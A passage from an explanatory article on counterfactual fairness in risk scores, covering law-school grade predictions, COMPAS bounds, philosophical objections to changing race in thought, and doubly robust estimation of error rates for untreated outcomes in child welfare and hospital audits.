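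### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and the law-school admission test. They believed that race and sex had influenced both predictors, so a score restricted to facts that race and sex had not influenced would have had nothing to use. They instead built one score from an estimate of each student's knowledge and another from the part of the college grades and test results left after subtracting what race and sex predicted. They compared these with two ordinary scores.

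| Information used | Prediction error (root mean squared error) |
| :--- | :--- |
| Grades, test, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and test | 0.894 |
| Remainders of grades and test | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

They then assumed that the knowledge model was true and used it to simulate each student's results as a member of another race or sex. Both ordinary scores shifted when race changed, though the shifts were smaller for the score that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference because the link between sex and the results was weak in the model.

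This test measures how much is lost by requiring fairness if the model is right. It can't show that the model is right, because the counterfactuals come from the same model. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually test causal methods on data that fit the assumptions, to see how the methods behave in finite samples.

Part of the model can be checked. If the remainders belong to the student, they should have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, rebuilt the scores and found that the remainders from the admission test clearly differed between groups, while inferred knowledge passed the same check. A correct model must pass this check, but many different models can pass it.

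### Two models that fit the same data

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) gives a mathematical example of how much the data leave undetermined. Silva is one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness.

In a version of the example with invented exam marks, boys average 60 and girls average 50. The marks in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. What would a girl who scored 60 have scored as a boy?

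Under one model, being a girl lowers every pupil's mark by exactly 10, so a girl who scored 60 would have scored 70 as a boy. Under another, a pupil's mark as a girl is independent of the same pupil's mark as a boy, so her mark could have been any boy's mark, with an average of 60. In general, her expected mark as a boy is 60 + 10ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a pupil's two marks.

Every value of ρ fits the data equally well. Even an experimenter who could assign sex at random couldn't find ρ, because each pupil would have only one of the two marks. For the same reason, a trial can't show how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms.

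Now suppose the school flags pupils who score below the average for their own sex. The girl isn't flagged. If ρ is 1, she wouldn't have been flagged as a boy either, and the flags are counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, she would have had a 28% chance of being flagged as a boy, so the same flags are counterfactually unfair.

Kusner and colleagues say in their original paper that nobody can fully test such assumptions, even with experiments on every variable. They advise treating the model as a provisional conjecture.

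### How far sensitivity analysis and bounds help

An auditor can at least find out how much the answer changes when an assumption fails. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when the model omits a hidden cause of two recorded facts. In the law-school data, for example, family wealth might raise both college grades and test results. The remainders would then be correlated, although the model treats them as independent.

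The method starts with a score that is fair under the original model. It then fits a second model that allows a chosen correlation between the remainders, and uses it to compute what each student's results would have been in another racial group. It feeds these results into the score and measures unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction. An auditor can repeat this for a range of correlations, find where the unfairness becomes unacceptable and ask experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible.

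In the law-school data, unfairness jumped at small correlations, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump came from a slight error in the model and the later rise from numerical instability. They found a similar pattern in a survey of British health service staff, where the score predicted employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation.

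In both datasets, the fair score's unfairness stayed below the level they calculated for ordinary scores. But they measured the two differently, which weakens the comparison. For the fair score, they measured how much its prediction changed with a student's race, while for the ordinary scores, they measured how far the predictions were from the fair score's.

The method also keeps the assumption that a person's remainder would be the same in either group. In the exam example, this means fixing ρ at 1, so the analysis can't help determine whether the girl would have scored 70 or 60.

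Bounds require fewer assumptions of this kind. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, leave the equations unspecified, sample many sets of equations that fit the data and the causal graph, and report the range that covers 95% of the answers. They used this method on the COMPAS reoffending scores to estimate how the chance of a high score (above 5 out of 10) would have changed for women in the data if those women had been men.

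| Women's record | Change in the chance of a high score |
| :--- | :--- |
| Up to two prior offences, charged with a misdemeanour | 8 to 47 points higher |
| Up to two prior offences, charged with a felony | From 6 points lower to 31 higher |
| More than two prior offences, charged with a misdemeanour | From 36 points lower to 7 higher |
| More than two prior offences, charged with a felony | 2 to 41 points lower |

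Only the first and last ranges show even the direction of the effect. These ranges leave out 5% of the sampled answers, so they are not the widest possible.

Rho and colleagues used an algorithm and some background assumptions to work out which variables influence which. The resulting graph had no path from race to the score, so the estimated effect of race was exactly zero. COMPAS therefore counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race, even though the share of Black defendants with high scores was 25 percentage points higher than the share of other defendants.

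They attribute that gap to hidden causes that race and the score share, such as where people live, and they still consider it unfair. The finding that race has zero effect depends on the graph being correct. In the diagram that introduces their paper, race does affect criminal records, because judges may be stricter with some defendants. If that happened to the people in the data, the effect might not be zero.

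### Newer methods and what they assume

Recent work has reduced the accuracy lost in meeting the criterion. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that the most accurate fair score is the average, weighted by group size, of the best prediction for the person as they are and the best prediction for the same person in the other group.

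Suppose a girl has a 60% risk of failing but would have had a 30% risk as a boy. If there are equal numbers of girls and boys, the most accurate fair score is 45% in both cases. This score is off by 15 points either way, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the expected squared error. The added error grows with the square of the difference that group membership makes.

The proof assumes that hidden traits are unrelated to the group and that a person's facts and group together determine those traits exactly. With real data, engineers must also estimate what the person's facts would have been in the other group. Zhou and colleagues show that errors in this estimate have a limited effect if the prediction changes smoothly with the facts. For example, if one exam mark changes the predicted risk by at most 1 percentage point, an error of up to 5 marks leaves the two scores at most 5 percentage points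 apart on average.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) correct a model's predictions without retraining the model. They assume that some method can recover each student's hidden ability exactly. Their correction ranks each student's prediction among those for students of the same group and ability, then replaces it with the average prediction at that rank and ability across groups. If the middle-ranked girl at some level of ability has a predicted grade of 62 and the middle-ranked boy has 70, both get 66 when the groups are the same size.

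On the law-school data, the new method raised the prediction error by 5% and left 0.9% of the original unfairness. A score based only on inferred knowledge raised the error by 9% and left about 0.2%. When a neural network estimated ability instead, the new method left 20% of the unfairness. All these figures were calculated as if the estimated ability were correct, so they can't be used to detect a bad estimate. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that bias can persist if the estimate still reflects group membership.

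Their counterfactual keeps a student's ability but redraws the student's luck, so someone who actually had a noisy neighbour may have a quiet one in the imagined world. This avoids the question of how one person's luck would carry over to another group, but it also changes the comparison, because the student is now compared with a typical person of equal ability instead of the same person in another group.

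Other methods change how auditors test a score. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test that measures the share of negative decisions that would become positive if the person's group changed, and the share of positive decisions that would become negative. The test still needs a causal model to estimate what else about the person would change with their group.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) avoids causal graphs by matching credit applicants of similar merit from different groups and checking whether the model's explanations for them agree. It compares two different people, so the result depends on how the auditor measures merit. Suppose the car insurer matched two drivers who like red cars equally (X = 6). The driver from group 1 would have an aggression of 4 and the driver from group 0 an aggression of 6, so their fair scores should differ.

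### Whether race or sex can be changed in thought

All of these calculations assume that it makes sense to change someone's group and keep everything else about them the same. Anthis and Veitch use a hypothetical Black defendant, Bob, to show how unclear this can be. If Bob were white, would his parents or grandparents also be white? Would the family still live in the same mostly Black neighbourhood, and would Bob have gone to the same school? Each answer gives a different criminal record and risk score.

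Kasirzadeh and Smart object more fundamentally, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), that changing a person's race in the calculation seems to make sense only if race is a biological attribute of the individual, a view they call scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social category that people use to describe and fight injustice, nobody can vary it separately from that injustice.

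The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports related criticisms. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that these counterfactuals reduce race to outward signs such as skin colour. Others doubt that a model can represent a social group as a separate variable that can be changed while every other equation stays the same.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes. Each might be possible on its own even if nobody could make them all at once. Experimenters already make one such change when they randomise the names on job applications. Silva adds that race can be complex and still have aspects that are causes.

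Experiments that change the name on a job application alter what an employer believes about the applicant but leave the applicant's qualifications the same. This comparison is narrower than the one most risk scores need. To correct exam marks for a lifetime of unequal treatment, a school must know what marks the pupil would have received after a different life. The objection therefore matters much less when correcting for a reader's prejudice than when correcting for a pupil's history. An auditor who uses the criterion should at least state which change they mean and the age at which it begins.

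*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) offers a different approach, called backtracking. The analyst keeps all the causal laws fixed and asks which background circumstances would have had to be different for the person to belong to another group. This avoids assuming that group membership can change on its own, but the analyst still has to specify which alternative circumstances are most relevant.

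### Whether the criterion is just equal flag rates

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to requiring equal flag rates. One half of their argument is that if a score depends only on hidden traits, and those traits have the same distribution in every group, then so does the score.

The other half of the argument starts with any score that has equal flag rates and defines the hidden trait as that score's output. By definition, changing a person's group doesn't change the trait, so the score stays the same and is counterfactually fair.

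Silva rejects this second step because calling a number a "trait" doesn't make it a cause. In the exam example, the school flags half the girls and half the boys whatever the value of ρ, but the flags are counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Generali Lince and colleagues give another example, using simulated data in which ability raises a measured fact in one group and lowers it in the other. Matching the groups' overall distributions left a quarter of the original unfairness, while matching people of equal ability removed it.

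A counterfactually fair score can still have unequal flag rates if it uses facts that group membership doesn't cause but that are more common in one group. The COMPAS analysis had this result for race. The rates can also differ when the auditor accepts some effects of group membership, such as the choice of course at Berkeley.

Rosenblatt and Witter disagree with Silva less than their papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their proof uses a "trivial" causal model they chose themselves, and they cite earlier work showing that the result can fail when someone else has fixed the model. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies equal flag rates in the simplest models, where nothing influences both the group and the hidden traits. In those models, a score with unequal flag rates violates counterfactual fairness, but a score with equal rates may also violate it.

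Rosenblatt and Witter also have a practical argument. They took an ordinary prediction of law-school grades, found each student's percentile within their own group, and gave the student the grade at that percentile of the whole population. The adjusted grades equalised the groups and had an error of 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their version of the knowledge score. The adjustment also kept students of the same group in their original order, while the knowledge score changed the order a great deal. Rosenblatt and Witter believe that keeping the order makes a correction easier to trust.

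Silva answers that we should expect scores that use different information to rank people differently. In the same data, the ranking from an ordinary regression is only weakly related to the ranking of students by their actual grades, so there is little reason to preserve the regression's ranking.

A rule can select groups at equal rates and still choose unfairly within a group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits equal shares of men and women but chooses only the women who faced the fewest barriers. A counterfactually fair rule would adjust for the barriers each applicant faced, as far as the causal graph represents them.

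### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy on the recorded data, as the law-school results show. Anthis and Veitch argue that the recorded data may be the wrong test of accuracy, because if they are biased, a fair score may be more accurate in an unbiased population.

They prove this for two kinds of bias in how people enter a dataset. In the first, both the outcome and the group affect who is included. For example, patients may be more likely to have a laboratory test if they have a disease or have more money. In this case, the result also requires the outcome to be as common in the biased data as in the unbiased population. In the second, inclusion depends on the group and the recorded facts, as when a bank has data only on people who chose to become its customers.

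Anthis and Veitch tested the first case by adding an artificial group and an artificial bias to a standard income dataset. On the biased data, an ordinary score was right 87.7% of the time and the fair score 86.1%. In the unbiased population, the ordinary score was right 85.7% of the time and the fair score 86.6%, as accurate as a score trained on unbiased data.

The proof assumes that group membership doesn't affect the outcome and is linked to it only through how the data came about. This holds for the drivers who like red cars, but not for pupils who do worse because teachers gave them less support.

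Anthis and Veitch also consider mismeasured outcomes, such as crimes that police record more often for one race. Of their cases, this is the closest to a label changed by treatment, because in both the recorded outcome differs from the one the score should predict. They do not guarantee that the fair score will be accurate in this case. In their experiment, it was right 82.0% of the time in the unbiased population, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary score and 86.7% for a score trained on the correct outcomes.

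They show that each of the three biases makes counterfactual fairness equivalent to a familiar group criterion, if their assumptions about the causal structure hold. If outcomes are mismeasured, the criterion is equal flag rates. If inclusion depends on the outcome, it is equalized odds. If inclusion depends on the recorded facts, it requires a flag to mean the same thing in every group. An auditor who is confident about the source of the bias can therefore test for counterfactual fairness without computing anyone's counterfactual.

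### When a fair score takes help away

Coston and colleagues' objection about the girl who needs a tutor is harder to answer. If her risk of failing is 60%, and would have been 30% had she been a boy, her most accurate counterfactually fair score is 45%. A school that tutors only students who score above 50% would not tutor her.

The same thing can happen to a whole group. In the school district described earlier, 120 of 300 minority pupils and 140 of 700 majority pupils would fail without a tutor. Suppose that group membership causes this difference and that the simplest causal model holds, so a counterfactually fair score must flag an equal share of each group. If the district has 260 tutors and flags 26% of each group, it flags 78 minority pupils and 182 majority pupils. At least 42 minority pupils who need a tutor then go without, and at least 42 majority pupils are flagged who don't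 need one.

Silva discusses a similar worry about university places and loans. A student from a disadvantaged group may still face discrimination after admission, and a business owner may still lose customers to prejudice. If the risk of failure is real, admitting the student or lending the money may not be a favour. Silva replies that a high risk doesn't make failure certain, and that institutions can share the burden of failure. A government could insure part of the loan, and a university could make it easy to transfer to another course. A bank could also use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and then rank the remaining applicants with the fair score.

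These replies work best when a low predicted risk brings an opportunity, such as a place or a loan, because ignoring the effects of discrimination then gives the person a chance that the ordinary score would have denied. When the decision is who gets a tutor, ignoring those effects takes away help that the ordinary score would have provided.

Even where counterfactual fairness should help, the result depends on the model. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic describe a law-school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. An applicant who earns average marks under those conditions is probably exceptional, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that a counterfactually fair score could treat this person like an average applicant who has no disability.

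Silva responds by assuming that nobody would do worse without the disability. Suppose two applicants both score 60. The disabled applicant would have scored 75 without the disability, and the other would have scored 45 with it. Averaging each applicant's scores with and without the disability gives the disabled applicant 67.5 and the other 52.5.

But the assumption guarantees only that the disabled applicant ranks no lower. If only exceptional disabled students apply, disabled and other applicants may have the same average marks. A simple model trained on applicants would then estimate that the disability has no effect and rank the two equally.

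Silva also separates predictions from decisions, which suggests a way for a school to avoid the problem with tutors. The school could use a counterfactually fair score to choose pupils for an advanced class, where past discrimination shouldn't count against them. It would assign tutors based on each pupil's risk of failing without one, whatever caused that risk.

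## Estimating error rates for outcomes that were never observed

A school that assigns tutors by each pupil's risk of failing without one needs to know how often its score gets that risk wrong, and whether it does so more often for one group. For group a, the two error rates are

cFPR(a) = P(S = 1 | Y0 = 0, A = a)

cFNR(a) = P(S = 0 | Y0 = 1, A = a).

The "c" stands for counterfactual, because Y0 replaces the recorded outcome Y. An auditor can estimate these rates only by making assumptions about the people who received the treatment.

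### Three assumptions in a child welfare office

*Consistency* means that a screened-out family's recorded outcome is its Y0. It also requires that investigating one family doesn't change another family's outcome, and Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable for a hotline. They gave all the children in a family the same treatment value.

"Screened out" must also mean the same thing in every case. If some workers close the call and others ring the family to offer help, the record mixes two baselines. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, warn that such hidden versions of a treatment are particularly likely in health records, because the data were not collected to study that treatment.

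*Exchangeability*, which the Allegheny County study also assumed, means that the decision to investigate is unrelated to Y0 among calls with the same recorded facts. It fails if workers investigate because a caller sounds panicked but don't record the panic.

*Positivity* means that every kind of call had some chance of being screened out. It fails if the office must investigate every call that alleges a serious injury, because that leaves no screened-out calls of that kind to learn from.

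Positivity is the easiest of the three to check against the data. With more than 1,000 facts per call, hardly any two calls are alike, so instead of counting the screened-out calls of each kind, an analyst estimates each call's chance of investigation and looks for chances close to 100%. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving those calls out, since workers who would almost certainly investigate don't need a score. The audit then covers only the remaining calls, which may include a smaller share of one group than of another.

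Researchers can partly check consistency by asking staff what they did and by looking for different versions of the treatment in good service records. These checks can't establish exchangeability, which concerns outcomes that the records don't contain.

### What the records leave open

Suppose a service has records of 100 people who are alike on every recorded fact. It treated 40 of them, and all 40 did well. Of the 60 it didn't treat, 20 did badly. How many of the 100 would have done badly if the service had treated nobody?

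At least 20 people would have done badly without treatment, because 20 went untreated and did badly. The number could be as high as 60, because treatment might have saved all 40 of the others.

| Treated people who would have done badly without treatment | Untreated risk for all 100 people |
| :--- | :--- |
| None of 40 | 20% |
| One in three | 33% |
| All 40 | 60% |

Each row produces the same records. Under exchangeability, the middle row is the correct one, because the treated people would have had the same risk without treatment as the untreated people, 20 out of 60. Nothing in the data favours that row over the others, and records of a million people in the same proportions would leave the same range. An auditor can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the treated and untreated people differ, without assuming that they are the same.

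Recording more facts can make exchangeability more believable but not testable, because treated and untreated people who match on the longer list may still differ in ways that weren't recorded. Boyer and colleagues also warn against adding every available fact. Adjusting for a fact that results from two hidden causes, one affecting treatment and the other affecting the outcome, can create a false link between treatment and outcome. Someone who knows how the office works therefore has to choose which facts to include.

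Random assignment is the one reliable way to make the assumption true.

### From the assumptions to a formula

Under these assumptions, an analyst can write the unobserved risk in terms of recorded data, which statisticians call identification. Write r0(x) for the untreated risk of people with recorded facts x:

r0(x) = E[Y0 | X = x]

= E[Y0 | X = x, D = 0] (by exchangeability)

= E[Y | X = x, D = 0] (by consistency).

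In the second line, the average Y0 among untreated people with facts x equals the average among everyone with those facts. The third line replaces Y0 with the recorded outcome, which is the same for untreated people. Positivity ensures there are untreated people to average over. The result is the share of untreated people with facts x who had the bad outcome.

The false negative rate takes three more lines:

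cFNR(a) = P(S = 0 and Y0 = 1 | A = a) / P(Y0 = 1 | A = a)

= E[(1 − S)·Y0 | A = a] / E[Y0 | A = a]

= E[(1 − S)·r0(X) | A = a] / E[r0(X) | A = a].

The first line is the definition of a conditional probability. The second uses the fact that (1 − S)·Y0 equals 1 for unflagged people who would have the bad outcome, and 0 for everyone else. For the third, people with the same facts all have the same flag, so averaging over them replaces Y0 with r0(X). The same steps give

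cFPR(a) = E[S·(1 − r0(X)) | A = a] / E[1 − r0(X) | A = a].

The last step requires that X determine the flag. If a company computes the score from facts the auditor can't see, the auditor can add the flag to X, as Wastvedt and colleagues do. This also helps if staff have seen the flag, because the flag may have influenced whom they treated.

X can contain many more facts than the score uses. Boyer and colleagues separate the facts needed for exchangeability from the few that are available when someone uses the score. An auditor could therefore evaluate a ten-question score using the families' full case files. This method works even if the score models nothing well, so it also applies to a score trained on recorded outcomes.

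### Three ways to evaluate the same score

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of evaluation can matter. An office receives 200 calls, half of them about families with a history of earlier calls. Without an investigation, 60% of the families with a history and 20% of the others would be the subject of another call. An investigation always prevents that further call, and exchangeability holds. The score flags every family with a history and no others.

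| | History (all flagged) | No history (none flagged) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Calls | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated, no further call | 50 | 20 |
| Screened out, another call | 30 | 16 |
| Screened out, no further call | 20 | 64 |

An auditor could compute the score's error rates in three ways.

| Evaluation | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Recorded outcomes, all calls | 70/154 = 45% | 16/46 = 35% |
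| Recorded outcomes, screened-out calls only | 20/84 = 24% | 16/46 = 35% |
| Estimated untreated outcomes, all calls | 40/120 = 33% | 20/80 = 25% |

Only the last row is correct. Using the recorded outcomes for all calls counts 30 families whom an investigation helped as false positives. Using only screened-out calls avoids that mistake, since their recorded outcomes are the untreated ones, but it covers the wrong mix of families. Families with a history make up half of all calls but only 50 of the 130 screened-out calls.

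For the last row, the auditor estimates r0 as 30/50 = 60% for families with a history and 16/80 = 20% for the rest, then applies these risks to all 200 calls. That gives 60 + 20 = 80 families who would have another call without an investigation. The score misses 20 of them.

Researchers who did think about potential outcomes usually evaluated a score only on untreated people. Coston and colleagues explain that this is risky for a hotline because workers are more likely to investigate when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse, and those cases also come with more information. A model may therefore separate high and low risk better among investigated families than among screened-out families about whom little is known.

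### The doubly robust estimator

An analyst with real data has to estimate r0(x) with a statistical model, which may be wrong. The analyst can instead model the treatment decision. The propensity score, e(x), is the chance that workers investigate a call with facts x. Each screened-out call counts as 1/(1 − e(x)) calls, so that it also represents similar calls that workers investigated. In the invented office, a screened-out family with a history counts twice, which turns 30 further calls into 60. One without a history counts 1.25 times, which turns 16 into 20. Weighting gives the right totals without any model of outcomes, but it fails if the model of the treatment decision is wrong.

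The doubly robust estimator combines the two. For each person, it computes

φ = r̂0(X) + (1 − D)/(1 − ê(X)) × (Y − r̂0(X)),

where the hats mark estimates. For a treated person, 1 − D is zero, so φ is just the predicted untreated risk. For an untreated person, it is the prediction plus a correction, which is the prediction's error multiplied by the person's weight.

The table applies this to six calls from the office, using estimates that happen to be right.

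| Call | Flag | Investigated | Another call | ê | r̂0 | φ |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.6 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | No | No | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 1.25 × 0.2 = −0.05 |
| 6 | No | No | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 1.25 × 0.2 = −0.05 |

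The values of φ add up to 1.5, so the estimated untreated risk is 1.5/6 = 25%. The false negative rate is the total φ for unflagged calls divided by the total φ for all calls, or 0.1/1.5 = 7%. The false positive rate is the total of 1 − φ for flagged calls divided by the same total for all calls, or 1.6/4.5 = 36%. To compare groups, the analyst repeats these calculations within each group.

A φ of 1.4 or −0.6 can't be read as one family's risk. Only averages of φ are meaningful, and with few people even those can give impossible error rates. If call 3 had also been followed by another call, its φ would be 1.4 and the estimated false positive rate would be −16%. Wastvedt and colleagues point out this problem and use a weighted formula whose result is always between 0 and 100%. It divides the total weight of flagged, untreated people who did well by the total weight of all untreated people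 who did well. For the six calls in the table, this gives 2/4.5 = 44%.

Their formula depends entirely on the model of treatment. They prefer it partly because doctors usually choose treatments for well-known reasons, while disease is harder to model. They also give doubly robust versions whose estimates stay within bounds.

### One wrong model, but not two

The 100 families with a history show what "doubly robust" means. Their true untreated risk is 60%, and workers investigate 50% of them. Suppose the analyst's models get one or both figures wrong.

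| Outcome model's estimate of risk | Treatment model's estimate of the chance of investigation | Doubly robust estimate of risk |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 30% (wrong) | 50% (right) | 60% |
| 60% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 60% |
| 30% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 49% |

In the first row, the 30 screened-out families with another call each have an error of 0.7, and the 20 without one each have an error of −0.3. These errors add up to 15, which the weight of 2 doubles to 30. Dividing by 100 families gives a correction of 30 percentage points, which raises the prediction to 60%. In the second row, the outcome model's errors cancel out, so multiplying them by the wrong weight doesn't change the estimate.

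In general, the bias for people with facts x is

(r̂0(x) − r0(x)) × (e(x) − ê(x)) / (1 − ê(x)).

The product of the two models' errors is zero if either model is right and small if both are nearly right. If each model is off by 0.1, for example, the product is about 0.01. This makes the method suitable for flexible machine learning models, which need a lot of data to become accurate.

Boyer and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a model's true AUC in an untreated population was 0.784, but the estimate from recorded outcomes was 0.742. When the treatment model was wrong, weighting gave 0.762 and the doubly robust estimator gave 0.782. When the outcome model was wrong, averaging the outcome model's predictions gave 0.777 and the doubly robust estimator gave 0.783. They report that every method was biased when both models were wrong. When they replaced the fixed formulas with flexible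 curves, the doubly robust estimate was 0.784.

None of this helps with a missing confounder. Suppose that workers investigate the half of the 100 families with a history who sound most frightened, that nobody records how frightened they sound, and that 90% of them would have another call without an investigation. The true untreated risk for all 100 families is then 75%. The outcome model still estimates the risk at 60%, the rate among screened-out families, and the treatment model still estimates the chance of investigation at 50%. Both match the records perfectly, so the corrections cancel out and the estimate is 60%, with no sign in the output that it is wrong.

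Analysts also have to split their data. As with any prediction model, they should evaluate the score on people whose records didn't train it. They should also train the outcome and treatment models on different records from those they apply them to, because a flexible model can memorise the outcomes in its training data. If it had memorised that call 2 was followed by another call, it would predict a risk near 100% for that family, its error would be close to zero, and the correction would disappear. In cross-fitting, the analyst divides the data into parts, makes predictions for each part with models trained on the others, and combines the results, so every record is used.

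### When the worse model looks better

In the simulation by Coston and colleagues, evaluating against recorded outcomes made the standard model look better than the model of untreated risk, although the standard model was worse. Evaluating the models only on untreated people was also inaccurate, because it ignored how the models performed on everyone else. The doubly robust evaluation was the most accurate, but the test was easy because the researchers' models of treatment and of untreated outcomes both had the correct form. Adding treatment as an input to the standard model didn't solve the problem.

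Boyer and colleagues found the same reversal in a smaller simulation. They trained one model on everyone's recorded outcomes and another on only untreated people, weighted to represent the whole population. The outcome was a number rather than yes or no, so they measured average squared error, where lower is better.

| | Error on recorded outcomes | Weighted estimate of error if nobody is treated | True error if nobody is treated |
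| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Standard model | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Model of untreated outcomes | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The recorded outcomes make the second model's error appear almost twice as large as the first's, although its true error is less than a third as large. The ranking also reversed when the researchers gave both models the wrong formula.

Data on real patients don't show what would have happened to treated people without treatment. Boyer and colleagues used data from a long-running American study to predict heart disease and strokes among people who had never taken statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Guidelines recommend statins for people whose risk without them is above 7.5%, but many participants started taking them during the study. Of 4,149 eligible people, 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease.

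On recorded outcomes, the standard model had an error of 0.069, and the model of risk without statins had an error of 0.072. Doubly robust estimates of the error without statins reversed the order, at 0.090 for the standard model and 0.087 for the other. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so the ranking is uncertain. It is clearer that both models would predict less well without statins than the recorded outcomes suggest.

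For the standard model, averaging the outcome model's predictions gave an estimated error of 0.086, and weighting gave 0.109. The two estimates should agree if both underlying models are right, so Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one model was probably wrong. Any auditor can make this comparison, and it takes little work. Agreement would not rule out a missing confounder, which can bias all the estimates in the same way.

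### Hospital audits and current software

Wastvedt and colleagues audited a score that an American health system used during the COVID-19 pandemic to decide which patients to transfer to special hospitals. They had data on 3,519 patients, and counted transfer as the treatment and readmission or death within 30 days as the outcome. Estimated error rates differed mostly between older and younger patients, and less by race within each age group.

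The researchers excluded 19 patients whose estimated chance of transfer was above 70%, because doctors would probably have transferred them whatever their score. They had too little data on younger Black patients to calculate a margin of error for the false negative rate. The score was built to predict intensive care, ventilation or death, but the audit used a slightly different outcome, which may explain some of the differences.

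Wastvedt and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the group labels among patients to judge whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. Their "u-value" is the share of shuffles in which the real gap exceeds the shuffled gap by more than a chosen margin, here 10 percentage points. A low value is evidence that any unfairness is within the margin.

Neher and Wolfson avoided hidden confounders by using a trial that randomly assigned drugs to heart attack patients. They estimated which of 30,510 patients would have died within 30 days on streptokinase rather than another clot-dissolving drug. Six models of the risk of death had similar accuracy overall, but their search found groups for which particular models were wrong. For example, one model underestimated the risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States. They didn't use cross-fitting, which matters less here because their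 models were simple and treatment was randomly assigned. They advise more caution with ordinary hospital records, where a doctor's unrecorded judgement may affect both treatment and outcome.

Software for this kind of evaluation is still limited. Van Egeraat (2026) released the first version of ipeval, a free R package, in May. It estimates how well a model would predict if everyone, or no one, got a treatment. By default it prints the assumptions behind the estimate, including exchangeability. In their guide to the package, van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven give an example in which a model that ignores confounding has the higher AUC on recorded outcomes (0.764 against 0.739). That model predicts a higher risk with treatment than without it, so a doctor who followed it would treat nobody, although the treatment works. If nobody were treated, there would be 25% more bad outcomes than the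 model predicts.

The package uses weighting alone, so it depends on a correct model of treatment. It handles only treatments given at a single point in time. It also doesn't report false positive or false negative rates, so an auditor of equalized odds would have to calculate them separately. Wastvedt and colleagues have published R code for those rates.

Treatments that continue for months need other methods, such as the one in *Prediction under interventions* (2023). *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that positivity is then harder to satisfy, because enough people must stay on the same treatment, or off it, throughout. Some researchers instead simulate what would have happened to patients without treatment and test a model on the simulated data. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* does this for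 prostate cancer and cautions that testing on simulated data isn't an independent test. The margins of error also leave out uncertainty about the simulation.

Several recent toolkits use the word "counterfactual" for something else. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a Python toolkit for auditing medical models across combinations of race and gender, and describes one part of it as a faithful translation of the code by Wastvedt and colleagues. But the printed false positive formula leaves out the weights, so it gives the rate among untreated people only. In the invented office, that would be 24% instead of 33%. The printed false negative formula contains Y0 itself, which no dataset has for everyone. The software may be correct even if the printed formulas are not, but a user should check it.

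Souligne and Subbian's own example, which predicts glaucoma surgery, uses a different part of the toolkit that has no treatment variable. The model identified 78% of the white women who had surgery but only 45% of the white men who did. Yet the u-values were close to zero, which they say can happen simply because group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

The toolkit's next application has the same limit. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) audited models that predict bleeding among 12,850 people taking antidepressants and strokes among 11,160 people with an irregular heartbeat. Its counterfactual assigns group membership at random. Many patients with an irregular heartbeat take blood thinners to prevent strokes, and the audit doesn't estimate how many strokes there would have been without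 them. The groups' margins of error also overlapped heavily, so the lack of clear differences is weak evidence of fairness.

*KAISEN* (2026), another toolkit for clinical models, has a test that alters facts linked to a patient's group and checks whether the prediction changes. Its documentation warns against reading this as a real change to a patient. The measure whose name is most likely to mislead an auditor is "counterfactual equalized odds", in Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction*, an open-source library from Amazon. It estimates how error rates would change if people belonged to another group, so a school that ran it on its tutoring score would not learn which pupils would have failed without a tutor.

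## Testing how much a hidden cause could change the finding

Outside randomised trials, the error rates in the last section all depend on assuming exchangeability. Doctors and caseworkers often act on things they never write down, so the assumption is rarely exactly true. An auditor can't adjust for an unrecorded fact, but can work out how strong its influence would have to be to overturn a finding. Sometimes part of the finding holds however strong that influence is.

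### Bounds that need no limit on the hidden cause

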